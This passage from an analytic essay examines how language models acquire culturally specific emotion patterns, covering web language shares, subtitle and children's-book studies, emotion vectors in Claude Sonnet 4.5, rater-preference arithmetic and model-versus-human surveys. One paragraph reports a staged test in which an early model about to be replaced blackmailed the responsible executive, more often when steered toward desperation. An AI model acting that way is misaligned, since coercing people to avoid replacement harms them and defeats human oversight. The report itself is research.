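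A model with a Western default could also be strongly influenced by post-training. It could not also resemble no population, unless the two descriptions apply to different emotions. For example, a model could treat anger much as Americans do but treat shame in a way that no population does.

Any of the other accounts could still be right if Khan and colleagues' view is only that questionnaires measure a model's pattern badly, but those accounts are all wrong if there is no pattern to measure.

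The hardest views to tell apart are those of Khan and colleagues and Kovač and colleagues, because both rely on the finding that irrelevant changes to a prompt alter the answer. They differ over whether the changes in the answers follow a pattern. If naming the grandmother's dish reliably led a model to mention her feelings, and the effect was strongest for dishes from places where refusing food is a serious slight, that would suggest that the context was selecting a learned pattern. If reversing the order of the possible answers had just as large an effect, Khan and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing. Kovač and colleagues admit that the changes they found were hard to predict. This weakens their case, because without predictions they could call any change a new perspective.

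## What the training text contains and what later training adds

A model can learn the niece's sense of what matters at a dinner only if something like it appears in the training text or someone rewards it in later training. The amount of text in each language is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to what the text contains or what later training rewards.

### How much of the web is in English

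Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, an organisation that distributes free copies of web pages in bulk. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Software guesses which languages each page contains, and Common Crawl reports the share of pages by main language. These figures don't account for how much text a page contains or for its other languages, such as Hindi in the comments under an English article.

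W3Techs (2026), which surveys whole websites, found that 49.7% used English at the end of June and 6.1% used Spanish, the second most common language. English had stood at 63.6% in January 2022, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Some of that fall probably comes from how the websites were counted. The German share fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and was back at 6.0% in 2026, and German websites are unlikely to have disappeared and returned on that scale.

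A representation ratio compares a language's text with its number of speakers:

representation ratio = share of the text ÷ speakers' share of the world's population

A ratio of 1 means that a language has text in proportion to its number of speakers. The table assumes a world population of 8.2 billion and uses round numbers for English speakers. The figures for Gujarati, a language of western India, and Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, come from Keenable's report on languages that are rare in Common Crawl. The report is an automatically generated analysis of a 2026 crawl, and nobody has fully checked it.

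| Language | Share of text | Speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all speakers | 49.7% of websites | about 1.5 billion | 2.7 |
| English, native speakers | 49.7% of websites | about 400 million | 10 |
| Gujarati, native speakers | 0.0127% of pages | 65.5 million | 0.016 |
| Amharic, native speakers | 0.0046% of pages | 35 million | 0.011 |

Among native speakers, the ratio for English is roughly 900 times the ratio for Amharic. Websites and pages are different units, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Hindi has about 600 million speakers, or about 7% of humanity, so it would need about 7% of the text to reach a ratio of 1. Hindi falls short, because no language except English is on more than 6.1% of websites, and the figure for Gujarati suggests that the shortfall is very large.

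These shares describe the raw text. Developers filter it before training and can change how much of each language they include. Google's MADLAD-400, for example, is a dataset of 3 trillion tokens in more than 400 languages.

The web can contain a lot about Gujarati families even when the ratio is low. People in Delhi and Lagos write novels, newspaper columns and complaints about their in-laws in English, and a model trained on these learns what offends people in Delhi and Lagos. Text in other languages may have been translated from text written elsewhere. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites come in more than one language, with an average of five each. At that rate, 100 websites would have about 160 language versions, 60 of them additional versions of the same site. Many of those are presumably translations. A hotel chain's page translated into Amharic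 would teach a model Amharic words, but probably little about what offends Amharic speakers.

### Shame in films, children's books and word associations

In *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2024) searched the English subtitles of 2,738 Bollywood and 2,697 Hollywood films released after 1990 for "shame", "pride" and related words. Both sets of subtitles were in English, so any differences between them must come from something other than language. The search found 5,409 passages that mentioned shame in the Bollywood films and 1,221 in the Hollywood ones. After adjusting for the amount of dialogue, the Bollywood rate was about four times as high. Passages about pride were almost equally common in both, so the difference isn't just due to Bollywood characters naming their emotions more often.

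Characters also spoke of shame differently. The Hollywood passages contained more words like "I" and "my", along with words for sadness and the past, as when someone regrets what he did. The Bollywood passages tended to use "you", with words for anger and the present, as when someone is being scolded. These tendencies are weak, and the strongest correlation was only 0.16.

Rai and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to give the reason for the shame in each passage, and sorted its answers into themes. Poverty, incompetence, causing harm and failing to take responsibility were more typical of Hollywood, while sexual behaviour, disrespect and departures from family norms or gender roles were more typical of Bollywood. In one Bollywood film the reason was giving birth to a girl, and in one Hollywood film it was not returning calls after sex. In both industries, however, women's shame was mostly about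 their sexual behaviour and men's was mostly about incompetence.

The word counts are firmer evidence than the reasons GPT-4 gave. The prompt for the Bollywood passages described GPT-4 as a social scientist studying Indian society, and one of the worked examples concerned parents ashamed that they couldn't marry off their daughters. This may have encouraged answers about family. An Indian volunteer who checked 100 of the Bollywood reasons judged 11% wrong, while an American volunteer judged 2% of the Hollywood reasons wrong. One volunteer may have been stricter, but the gap could also mean that GPT-4 understood American shame better than Indian shame.

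Even the counts depend on translators, since most of the Bollywood dialogue was in Hindi. If translators habitually turn a common Hindi scolding into "shameless", the total rises even if the characters feel no more shame. The search also missed shame that nobody names, as when a guest refuses a plate and the room goes quiet. When Rai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find such unnamed shame in 200 other passages, it picked out 25, and both human checkers agreed with only five of those.

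Boiger, De Deyne and Mesquita (2013), in *Emotions in “the world”*, found that shame appeared more often in popular children's books in one Western country than in another. They compared the 19 best-selling books for children up to the age of eight in the United States with the same number in Dutch-speaking Belgium. Two people looked for passages that named or plainly described anger or shame. Shame appeared in five of the Belgian books and none of the American ones, but the difference would not have been statistically reliable if only four Belgian books had contained it. Anger appeared in six American and four Belgian books, a difference too small to be meaningful. Every Belgian book that contained anger also contained shame, usually because a character realised what harm his temper had done.

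The American students the researchers interviewed could describe times they had felt humiliated, so Americans do feel shame. Books for small children are an extreme case of a general problem. A model learns how often people write about an emotion, which may be very different from how often they feel it.

Boiger and colleagues also used word associations from 38,497 Americans and 63,729 Belgians, who gave the first three words that came to mind for each word they saw. They represented each word by the answers people had given to it and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the words for anger and shame were to words for various responses.

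In both countries, words for anger were closer to words for attacking someone, such as "yell" and "hit", than to words for keeping away, such as "ignore" and "leave". The gap was 0.051 in the United States and 0.018 in Belgium. In the United States, words for shame were 0.021 closer to words for suppressing it than to words for approaching others, such as "talk" and "explain". There was no reliable difference for shame in Belgium.

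The researchers wrongly predicted that Belgians would link anger equally with attacking and withdrawing, and would link shame more with approaching people than with suppression. Some of the word lists are also doubtful. For example, "cry" and "laugh" both count as ways of suppressing shame. Still, the differences between the countries are reliable, and they concern which words tend to go together, the kind of pattern a language model learns. They also suggest that "Western" is too broad a name for a model's default pattern, because a model would learn somewhat different things about shame from American and Belgian writers.

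### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

None of this shows what a model retains from its training text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of emotion concepts in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each of 171 English emotion words, such as "proud" and "desperate", with a character who feels that emotion. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and averaged them for each emotion. From each average they subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left, for "guilty", what distinguished the stories about guilt from the others. Finally, they removed patterns that also appeared in unemotional text. This produced a list of numbers, called a vector, for each emotion. The researchers can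 measure how strongly a vector is active at any point in a text by comparing it with the model's activations there.

The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotion words. The "guilty" vector was active when a user had forgotten his mother's birthday and she found out he was at a party, and the "angry" vector was active when a colleague took credit for a user's work. In another test, the researchers changed only the dose of a painkiller that a user mentioned taking. As the dose became dangerous, "afraid" grew more active and "calm" less active.

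Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's behavior by adding them to its activations, a technique called steering. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference, and steering with "hostile" lowered it enough to reduce that preference from 50% to about 15%. In a staged test, an early version of the model was about to be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% with "desperate" and never with "calm".

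The effects on advice matter more for moral salience. One user claimed that his paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that he was remembering the coincidences and forgetting the misses. With "loving" added, it told him to paint with intention. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at him and ordered him in capital letters to see a psychiatrist. If the young man asked about the refused plate, similar changes inside the model could probably determine whether it comforted or scolded him.

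Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the model's "angry" representation was active when, during training, the model refused to help design features that would exploit children. It was also active in response to a request to keep young, low-income users spending. Both cases resemble triggers of indignation, but people in most societies would object to them, so they don't show whose pattern the model has. The paper also describes a separate representation for characters who stay outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry, so the model may be able to distinguish the niece's anger from her calm face.

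The "guilty" vector is more suggestive. The words it makes the model most likely to produce include "guilt", "conscience" and "shame". Californians link shame and guilt, but the people Fessler studied in Bengkulu did not. One word is slim evidence, though, and we might expect a vector built from English stories to follow English usage. Researchers could test this by rebuilding the vectors from Indonesian stories and checking whether the one for guilt still makes the model more likely to produce words for shame.

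The experiments described here used English emotion words and English prompts, so they can't show whether the model has one concept of shame for all languages or several. The five words that "surprised" promotes most include a Chinese character that means "shake" and appears in words for shock, which hints that some concepts cross languages. But a concept that works in every language could still be an English concept, as Havaldar and colleagues fear.

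Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories itself, so the events in them are the ones the model associates with each emotion. Sorting the stories about shame by trigger, as Rai and colleagues sorted film scenes, would give a fairly direct picture of the model's default pattern, including whether its ashamed characters had mostly let themselves down or disgraced their families.

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as broad concepts that the model applies in many contexts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) disputes part of the evidence for this. It repeats the procedure with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, based on the words that usually occur near it. These vectors could identify the emotion in new stories, even when the writer was not allowed to use the emotion's name. For instance, the desperate man in Anthropic's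 example faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The example never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that usually occur near it.

The objection works well against the claim that recognising emotions in stories requires more than word associations. It applies less well to the painkiller test, where only the number changed, and it doesn't explain the effects of steering. The dispute matters less for the transmission of culture, because word associations differ between Americans and Belgians, and a model that learned only those would still have learned part of a cultural pattern. Neither side needs to suppose that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) treats Anthropic's results as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

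### How a majority of raters becomes a rule

Post-training works on whatever pretraining has left in the model. Raters' choices usually reach it through a reward model's scores. A common formula relates the scores of two replies, A and B, to the probability that a rater prefers A:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose reply A tells the young man he did nothing wrong, and reply B says he may have hurt the grandmother. Of 100 raters, 80 come from places where most people think like his colleague, and 80% of them prefer A. The other 20 come from places where most people think like the niece, and only 20% prefer A. Altogether, 68 raters prefer A, which the formula converts to a lead of 0.75 points for A.

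The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the ideal result is a chatbot whose earlier odds of giving A are multiplied by e^(lead ÷ penalty strength). If it was equally likely to give either reply before, a penalty strength of 1 would make it give A 68% of the time, the same as the raters. With a strength of 0.5 the odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, and with 0.1, a value that developers often use, they reach almost 1,900 to 1. Actual training stops well short of this ideal but shifts the odds in the same direction. A moderate majority among the raters can become almost a rule for the chatbot, with the niece's side of the argument disappearing from its replies.

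This is one way an assistant could end up with a pattern that no society shares. Even among the colleague's neighbours, one person in five thought the grandmother deserved a mention.

A developer can write principles that state openly what the model should value, but someone or something still has to apply them. If the principle is to prefer the less harmful reply, the choice between A and B depends on whether the grandmother counts as harmed, and a model's answer to that will probably come from what it learned in pretraining. Turiel and Shweder's dispute about the widow and the fish shows how much can depend on whether someone is thought to be harmed. A principle about respecting people's choices would favour A more directly, and one about considering everyone at the table would favour B.

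### Before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same prompts before and after post-training and compared how active each emotion vector was just before the reply began. Some prompts were neutral, and others were emotionally difficult, such as a question about how the model felt about being withdrawn from service.

The correlation between the model's emotion activations before and after post-training was 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for difficult ones. The lower figure means that the earlier activations account for about 45% of the variation in the later ones. The model therefore kept much of what it had learned from text, but post-training changed its activations more on difficult prompts. "Brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" became less so. The researchers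 suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both flattery and hostility.

In one exchange, a user said he had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood him, and he no longer needed his family's opinions. Before post-training, the model replied that it was honoured by his trust but worried about his isolation, and that it thought his family acted out of love. After post-training, it replied more bluntly that cutting off his family was a warning sign. We might have expected the opposite change if raters generally rewarded replies that leave people to make their own choices. One exchange can't establish what raters reward, but it is a reason not to assume that post-training always favours autonomy over family.

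The vectors shifted in similar ways for neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of changes. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the model's manner in general, even on subjects that call for no particular emotion. This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Ryan and colleagues that post-training doesn't change a model's preferences on subjects it doesn't cover. Both could be right if tone spreads more easily than opinions from one subject to another. Post-training might then make a chatbot gentler about the refused plate without making it more likely to notice the grandmother.

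Neither result directly measures moral salience. Ryan and colleagues compared opinions. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used prompts about the assistant itself, and an assistant that is less spiteful when a user insults it may be just as indignant as before on someone else's behalf.

Comparing the two versions also doesn't fully separate the effects of human writing from those of post-training. When the researchers asked the earlier version about its possible withdrawal, it described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic". So it had already learned from text about AI assistants, and perhaps from conversations with them. As more such text appears online, later models will learn some of the results of earlier models' post-training before their own post-training begins.

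Anthropic thinks that choosing the pretraining text may be an especially powerful way to shape a model's emotional responses, since its emotion representations seem to come largely from that text. It proposes choosing text that shows healthy emotional habits, such as "composed empathy" and warmth that respects boundaries. Anyone who does this will have to decide what counts as healthy, and the answer could easily vary by culture. On Boiger and Mesquita's account, many Japanese people would count a readiness to feel ashamed as healthy.

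### Separating the text from the raters

A developer could separate the two influences by varying them independently. It would pretrain two models of the same size on equal amounts of English text, one by American writers and the other by Indian writers, with conversations with AI assistants removed from both sets of text. Using only English would rule out differences between languages. The developer would then train one copy of each model on ratings from Americans and another on ratings from Indians, with both groups judging replies to the same questions. The two groups should have similar education and income, since young adults in Recife and Philadelphia differed more by class than by city.

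Researchers would tell all four assistants about everyday events, including dinners like the one with the refused plate, and ask an open question such as what the guest should do next. They would count how often each assistant brought up the slight. Half the events should come from each country, because Kirchner and colleagues' results depended on where the stories came from. These are invented results:

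| Replies that mention the slight | American raters | Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| American text | 10% | 12% |
| Indian text | 40% | 60% |

Here the choice of raters makes almost no difference to the model that learned from American text, but it changes the other model's result by 20 percentage points. This would suggest that raters can strengthen a concern only if the model has already learned it from the text. If both rows showed 10% and 50% instead, the difference would come from the raters, and the origin of the text would hardly matter.

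The researchers should also test the two models before any raters see them. At that stage they don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers should give them the beginning of a story, up to where the guest waves the plate away, and compare the probabilities they assign to different endings. If the model trained on Indian text already gave a high probability to the room going quiet, but the assistants built from it rarely mentioned the slight, post-training would have hidden a pattern that the model still had.

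The experiment needs only two pretraining runs, which would be affordable with small models. But a small model may learn that theft is shameful, an idea common in almost any collection of stories, and never learn about the plate.

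## How models' emotional responses compare with people's

Researchers can put the same questions to an existing model and to people in several countries, then see whether the model's answers match those of Americans, of the people the question concerns, or of nobody. Because the researchers supply the event or emotion word, the results can show how a model responds when asked about someone refusing a plate of food, but not whether it would notice the refusal in a longer story.

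### Pride and shame in GPT-3

According to psychologists, Americans tend to show pride openly and dislike shame, while Japanese people are more accepting of shame and hold back pride. In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues, who also found that multilingual models pull emotion words towards English, tested whether models had learned this difference. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, six scenarios that could provoke either emotion, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. They then measured the probability it assigned to sentences like "I feel proud" and "I feel ashamed" as the next line, in English and in Japanese.

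Researchers expected sentences about pride to be more probable in English and those about shame to be more probable in Japanese, but they found no consistent difference. The test was crude because it added up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence, and a sentence that takes more tokens in Japanese will tend to get a lower total whatever the model has learned about shame. Comparing "proud" with "ashamed" within each language first would have been safer.

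Another of their tests did show a faint difference. They used a multilingual model's representations to place "I am ashamed" on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and the English phrase came out slightly more unpleasant than the Japanese one. They had also predicted that English pride would come out as more intense than Japanese pride, but it did not, and they called the results inconclusive.

A broader comparison, *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (2023), used 428 situations that provoke negative emotions and 1,266 responses from people. Five models from OpenAI and Meta generally gave answers that suited the situation, but none closely matched the human answers. The human answers came from a mixed group, so the mismatch doesn't show which people the models were closest to.

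### Four hundred questions in six countries

Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, compared models with people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India. They collected 400 questions that didn't name an emotion, on family, food, dress, religion and manners. One was how you would feel if you hadn't tipped a waiter. At least five native speakers in each country answered every question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that country.

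The correct answers differed widely between countries. The Emirati answers matched the Ethiopian answers on 55% of questions and the German answers on the same share, the highest agreement between any two countries. The German and Indian answers matched on only 29%. Some of this disagreement was about whether to report an emotion at all. The correct answer was "neutral" for 87% of the questions in Germany, 58% in the Emirates and 50.5% in the United States.

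The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the correct answer.

| Country | Asked in English, no country named | Asked in English, country named | Asked in the local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 63% | 64% | 65% |
| United States | 58% | 60% | (English) |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 55% | 48% |
| Ethiopia | 48% | 54% | 29% |
| Germany | 46% | 51% | 50% |
| India | 37% | 40% | 40% |

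The first column is the closest thing to a test of the default pattern, since it compares answers that models gave without any mention of a country with six sets of human answers. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 all came closest to the Mexicans, and all four matched the Germans less often than they matched the Emiratis or the Ethiopians. Belay and colleagues conclude that models represent the United States, Mexico and Germany best. However, of the ten models they tested without naming a country, only Aya-101 clearly scored highest on those three. A simple Western default would not predict GPT-4's results, with Mexico ahead of the United States and Germany behind the Emirates and Ethiopia.

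The German result probably has little to do with German manners, though. A program that answered "neutral" to every question would have scored 87% for Germany, while the best of the 11 models scored 72%. It would also have scored higher than GPT-4 for the Emirates. A model that tends to predict an emotion will lose marks wherever people say they feel nothing, even if it has learned their customs well, so these scores partly measure how readily a model names an emotion.

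Naming the country changed GPT-4's score by at most six percentage points in English. Belay and colleagues print its answers to seven questions with each of six countries named, and six of the questions got the same answer for every country. GPT-4 predicted guilt about a missing tip everywhere, although the German and Emirati majorities felt nothing in particular. It also predicted anger everywhere at parents who arrange a marriage without asking, which was correct only for the United States and the Emirates. These are selected examples, but they suggest that GPT-4 mostly predicted the same reactions regardless of country. Copying the Ethiopian answers would have scored at least as well for the Emirates as GPT-4's 55%.

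The test's labels seriously limit what it can show about shame, disgust and indignation. Belay and colleagues told participants to count shame as guilt, and they offered no label for disgust. Indignation falls under anger, which also includes annoyance when nobody has done anything wrong.

### What "guilt" and "shame" mean in English and Korean

Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, asked about the meanings of emotion words, not about situations. They had 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers rate pairs of emotions from 0 (completely different) to 100 (very similar), then averaged the ratings for every possible pair of 57 emotions. They then collected ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in both languages.

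English and Korean speakers' ratings correlated at 0.72. The two groups broadly agreed about which emotions are pleasant and which are unpleasant, but English speakers thought guilt and shame were more alike than Korean speakers did. This resembles Fessler's contrast between California and Bengkulu.

| Model and language of the prompt | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
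|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The correlation of 0.77 with Korean speakers is only slightly higher than the 0.72 that English speakers reach, and they may know nothing about Korean. Most of the models' agreement with Korean speakers could therefore come from what the two languages share. Prompting in Korean moved both models' ratings slightly towards those of Korean speakers. When Kwon and colleagues used the two groups' ratings together to predict the models', the weight on the Korean ratings rose from about 0.1 with English prompts to about 0.4 with Korean ones, but the weight on the English ratings was still about 0.7.

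This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that the models learned a Western pattern, because they resembled one population very closely and still did when the language changed. If a Korean user tells one of these models that she is ashamed, it may assume too readily that she also feels guilty.

The researchers chose the 57 emotions in English and then translated them, which favours English and leaves out any Korean emotion that has no English name. Their translators initially agreed on only about two-thirds of the translations. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for the gap, since each pair averaged about 16 English ratings and 14 Korean ones. The study also can't show what provokes these emotions, because two people may agree exactly on how shame differs from guilt but be ashamed of different things.

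### Americans and Latin Americans

Psychologists call emotions such as friendly feelings and guilt engaging because they tie a person to others, and emotions such as pride and anger disengaging because they assert the person's independence. *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Carlier and colleagues, 2020) compared how strongly people in different countries would express the two kinds. The 598 participants in its first study were 197 Mexicans, 203 Chileans and 198 European Americans, meaning white Americans without Hispanic ancestry.

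Participants imagined doing well or badly in an exam or assignment, and learning that something good or bad had happened to their friends or family. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would show eight social emotions, including pride, shame, guilt and anger, when talking about it with friends and family. Across all eight, the Latin Americans said they would show engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while the European Americans said the reverse.

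In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to six models: a small GPT model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered as a white American, as a Mexican and as a Chilean, with the Latin American prompts in Spanish. The original study's 12 emotions, including four basic ones such as calm, made 48 combinations of emotion and situation. The researchers put each combination to each model 190 times per persona, for a total of 164,160 answers.

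The researchers compared whole sets of ratings because averages can hide large differences. Suppose five people rate how strongly they would show pride as 1 and five rate it as 5, while a model answers 3 ten times. Both averages are 3, but to turn the people's ratings into the model's, we would have to move each rating by two points. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one set into the other, so here it is 2. It doesn't show which set is higher, so the researchers checked that with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares how the ratings in the two sets rank against each other.

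The table gives how many of the six models matched the human result, showed no reliable difference, or reliably showed the opposite. In the last column, the prompts for Mexicans and Chileans were in English too.

| Human result | Spanish prompts for Latin Americans: match / no difference / opposite | English prompts for everyone: match / no difference / opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans show engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
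| European Americans show disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 6 |
| Among positive emotions, people show engaging ones more | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 / 1 / 5 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Among negative emotions, people show disengaging ones more | 5 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| That gap is larger for European Americans | 2 / 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
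| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 / 1 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| People show positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 / 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 / 0 |

All six models portrayed every group as favouring engaging emotions. This was wrong for European Americans, the group we might expect the training text to describe best. It was correct for Latin Americans, but since the models didn't distinguish between groups, this is little evidence that they had learned anything specific about Latin Americans.

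The models went wrong mainly by overrating friendly feelings and closeness in European Americans, as the rows about positive and negative emotions show. The European Americans themselves favoured friendly feelings and closeness over pride and self-esteem, and anger and frustration over shame and guilt. The second preference must have been stronger, because they favoured disengaging emotions overall. Five of the six models reproduced both preferences, but they rated friendly feelings and closeness so highly for everyone that engaging emotions scored higher overall.

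The models also differed from people on shame and anger in one of the four situations, doing badly in an exam. Both groups of people would show more anger and frustration than shame and guilt. Four of the models rated the two pairs about equally, and GPT and Qwen rated shame and guilt higher. The models might advise a student who is simply furious about failing an exam not to be too hard on himself.

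These results concern only expressed emotion. The niece who hides her anger at dinner would give anger a low rating on this questionnaire, and so would a guest who felt none. None of the four situations describes wrongdoing, so the anger in the study is mostly not indignation.

The second human study would be a better test for shame. It compared Colombian, American and Japanese participants, about 550 in all, according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). The Japanese participants were less expressive overall but showed more guilt and shame than either other group. If models portray everyone as warm, they should do especially badly at imitating people who are reserved about friendly feelings and open about shame. Bhattacharyya and colleagues plan to extend their work to East Asian cultures such as Japan's.

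### Mistakes in the paper

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' paper contains several slips, including a table of emotions that contradicts the text by listing anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging. The text is right, since Salvador and colleagues count guilt among the engaging emotions and *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* uses anger as an example of a disengaging one. If the researchers had used the table's labels in their analysis, their results for negative emotions would be meaningless. They seem unlikely to have done so, because they treat shame and guilt as the engaging pair when they describe those results.

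The paper also gives each model an overall score, adding one point for each match and subtracting one for each opposite result. Phi's results add up to 0 and Qwen's to 3, but the paper lists 2 and 4. These errors don't affect the counts in the table above, which come from the individual results. The researchers also write that Qwen matched people on whether European Americans have the larger gap for negative emotions, and that Mistral showed the opposite pattern, but they record no reliable difference for either model. They call the GPT model GPT-4o mini in the main text and o4-mini, which is a different model, in an appendix.

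This makes the smaller differences between models less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the main finding, since all six models failed in the same direction.

### Why English prompts helped

All six models portrayed Mexicans and Chileans more accurately overall in English than in Spanish. In English, five of them portrayed Latin Americans as more expressive than European Americans, compared with two in Spanish. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models have learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text.

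Other explanations are possible. The American persona always answered in English, so the original comparison was between Spanish and English answers. If a model tends to give milder ratings in Spanish, its Latin American personas will look less expressive even if it has learned a lot about Latin Americans. Using English for every persona removes that problem. A model could also pass this test by learning only the stereotype, common in English text, that Latin Americans are emotional, because the human data happen to agree with it.

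The researchers also asked each model directly, always in English, whether a European American or a Latin American would express a given emotion more strongly in a given situation. Four of the models chose the Latin American more often, from 54% of the time for Phi to 86% for Gemini. Mistral chose the Latin American only 14% of the time and Qwen 2%, although these were the two models whose original ratings had made Latin Americans more expressive. A model's direct comparison of two groups can evidently differ from the ratings it gives when role-playing their members.

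In another version, the models chose between an engaging and a disengaging emotion.

| Model | Engaging emotion chosen for Latin Americans | Engaging emotion chosen for European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemini | 58.7% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| Phi | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen | 96.7% | 69.0% |

Only Gemini chose disengaging emotions more often than engaging ones for European Americans, so the researchers count the other five models as wrong. But every model except Phi chose engaging emotions less often for European Americans than for Latin Americans. These models got the direction of the difference right but chose engaging emotions too often for both groups. No human participants made these choices, so we don't know what the correct percentages would be.

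### The same American 190 times

People disagreed with each other far more than the models disagreed with themselves. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of ratings in use:

effective number = e^(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers at each point of the scale. If answers are spread evenly over all six points, the effective number is 6. If half are 4 and half are 5, it is 2, and if 90% are 4 and 10% are 5, it is about 1.4. European American participants averaged 4.9, and the models playing them averaged 2.8. Mexican and Chilean participants averaged 5.3, and the models playing them averaged 3.3 and 3.2 respectively.

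Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick less probable words more often, had little effect on most models. It made Qwen's American answers much more varied, but Qwen's overall match with people got worse.

The uniformity of these answers is a good reason not to use them in place of a survey, but it is weak evidence about culture. The researchers asked for answers from "a white American person" 190 times without specifying an age, job or temperament. One real American who took the survey 190 times would probably give similar answers each time too. A fairer test would describe 190 different people and check whether the answers varied as real people's do.

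The repetition also affects the counts of matches and mismatches. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even a tiny difference between two personas becomes statistically significant and counts as much as a large one. The researchers abandoned the original study's statistical method because of this problem. Their distances and plots are therefore better than the counts for judging how wrong a model was.

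### English meanings and an assistant's manners

Kwon and colleagues studied what emotion words mean and found models that closely resembled English speakers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied how strongly people show emotions and found models that could not imitate white Americans. Both findings can be right, though they seem to disagree about whose pattern the models have, because a model could learn the meanings from English text and get its warmth from somewhere else.

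Models probably learn the meanings of emotion words from text. Havaldar and colleagues' results suggest this, and so does *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), which reports that Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, represents emotions with a similar geometry in different languages. The similarity suggests that the model uses one set of emotion concepts across languages, but it can't show whether those concepts are English or common to all the languages tested.

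The warmth looks more like a pattern of AI assistants' own. The six models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 on average but with people's at only 0.47, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference between models from different countries. If they correlated individual ratings rather than averages, people's greater variety would lower the second figure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause, since raters may prefer replies that are friendly towards the user, but they did not compare models before and after post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues made that comparison with Sonnet 4.5, and their results only partly support the idea. Post-training made the model less spiteful, but also less playful and less enthusiastic.

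The training text could also explain the models' warmth. American books and websites may contain far more friendliness than Americans say they would show, just as the bestselling American children's books contained no shame. If so, the models learned a pattern from Western text that doesn't match how Western people say they would respond. Repeating the experiment with versions of the models from before post-training would help separate these explanations.

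In the direct choices, most models moved in the right direction when the persona changed, which gives some support to the idea that models contain many patterns. Other researchers have also found that a nationality persona can change the emotion a model predicts. Mistral and Qwen reversed when the question took a different form, which is evidence that models have no stable pattern. But the American persona remained too warm in five of six models despite that change, so at least one part of their behaviour is fairly stable.

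Dudy and colleagues (2024) compared models with American and Japanese people on mixed emotions, such as being both pleased and uneasy about the same event. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, that study also found that models did not fully match people. This agrees with the other results but doesn't help to choose between Western inheritance and a pattern of the assistant's own, since either would lead to a poor match with Japanese people. The two accounts differ in how closely models should match Americans, and that match was very good for the meanings of words, moderate for everyday events and poor for showing emotion.

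All the models in these studies are older than the leading ones of October 2026, most by more than a year, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that newer versions may behave differently. If a model fails because its training data contain too little about a country, a newer one trained on more should do better. More data may not correct excessive warmth, though. A newer model could still portray white Americans as friendlier than they are if the people who rate its replies continue to reward friendliness.

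## What models raise without being asked

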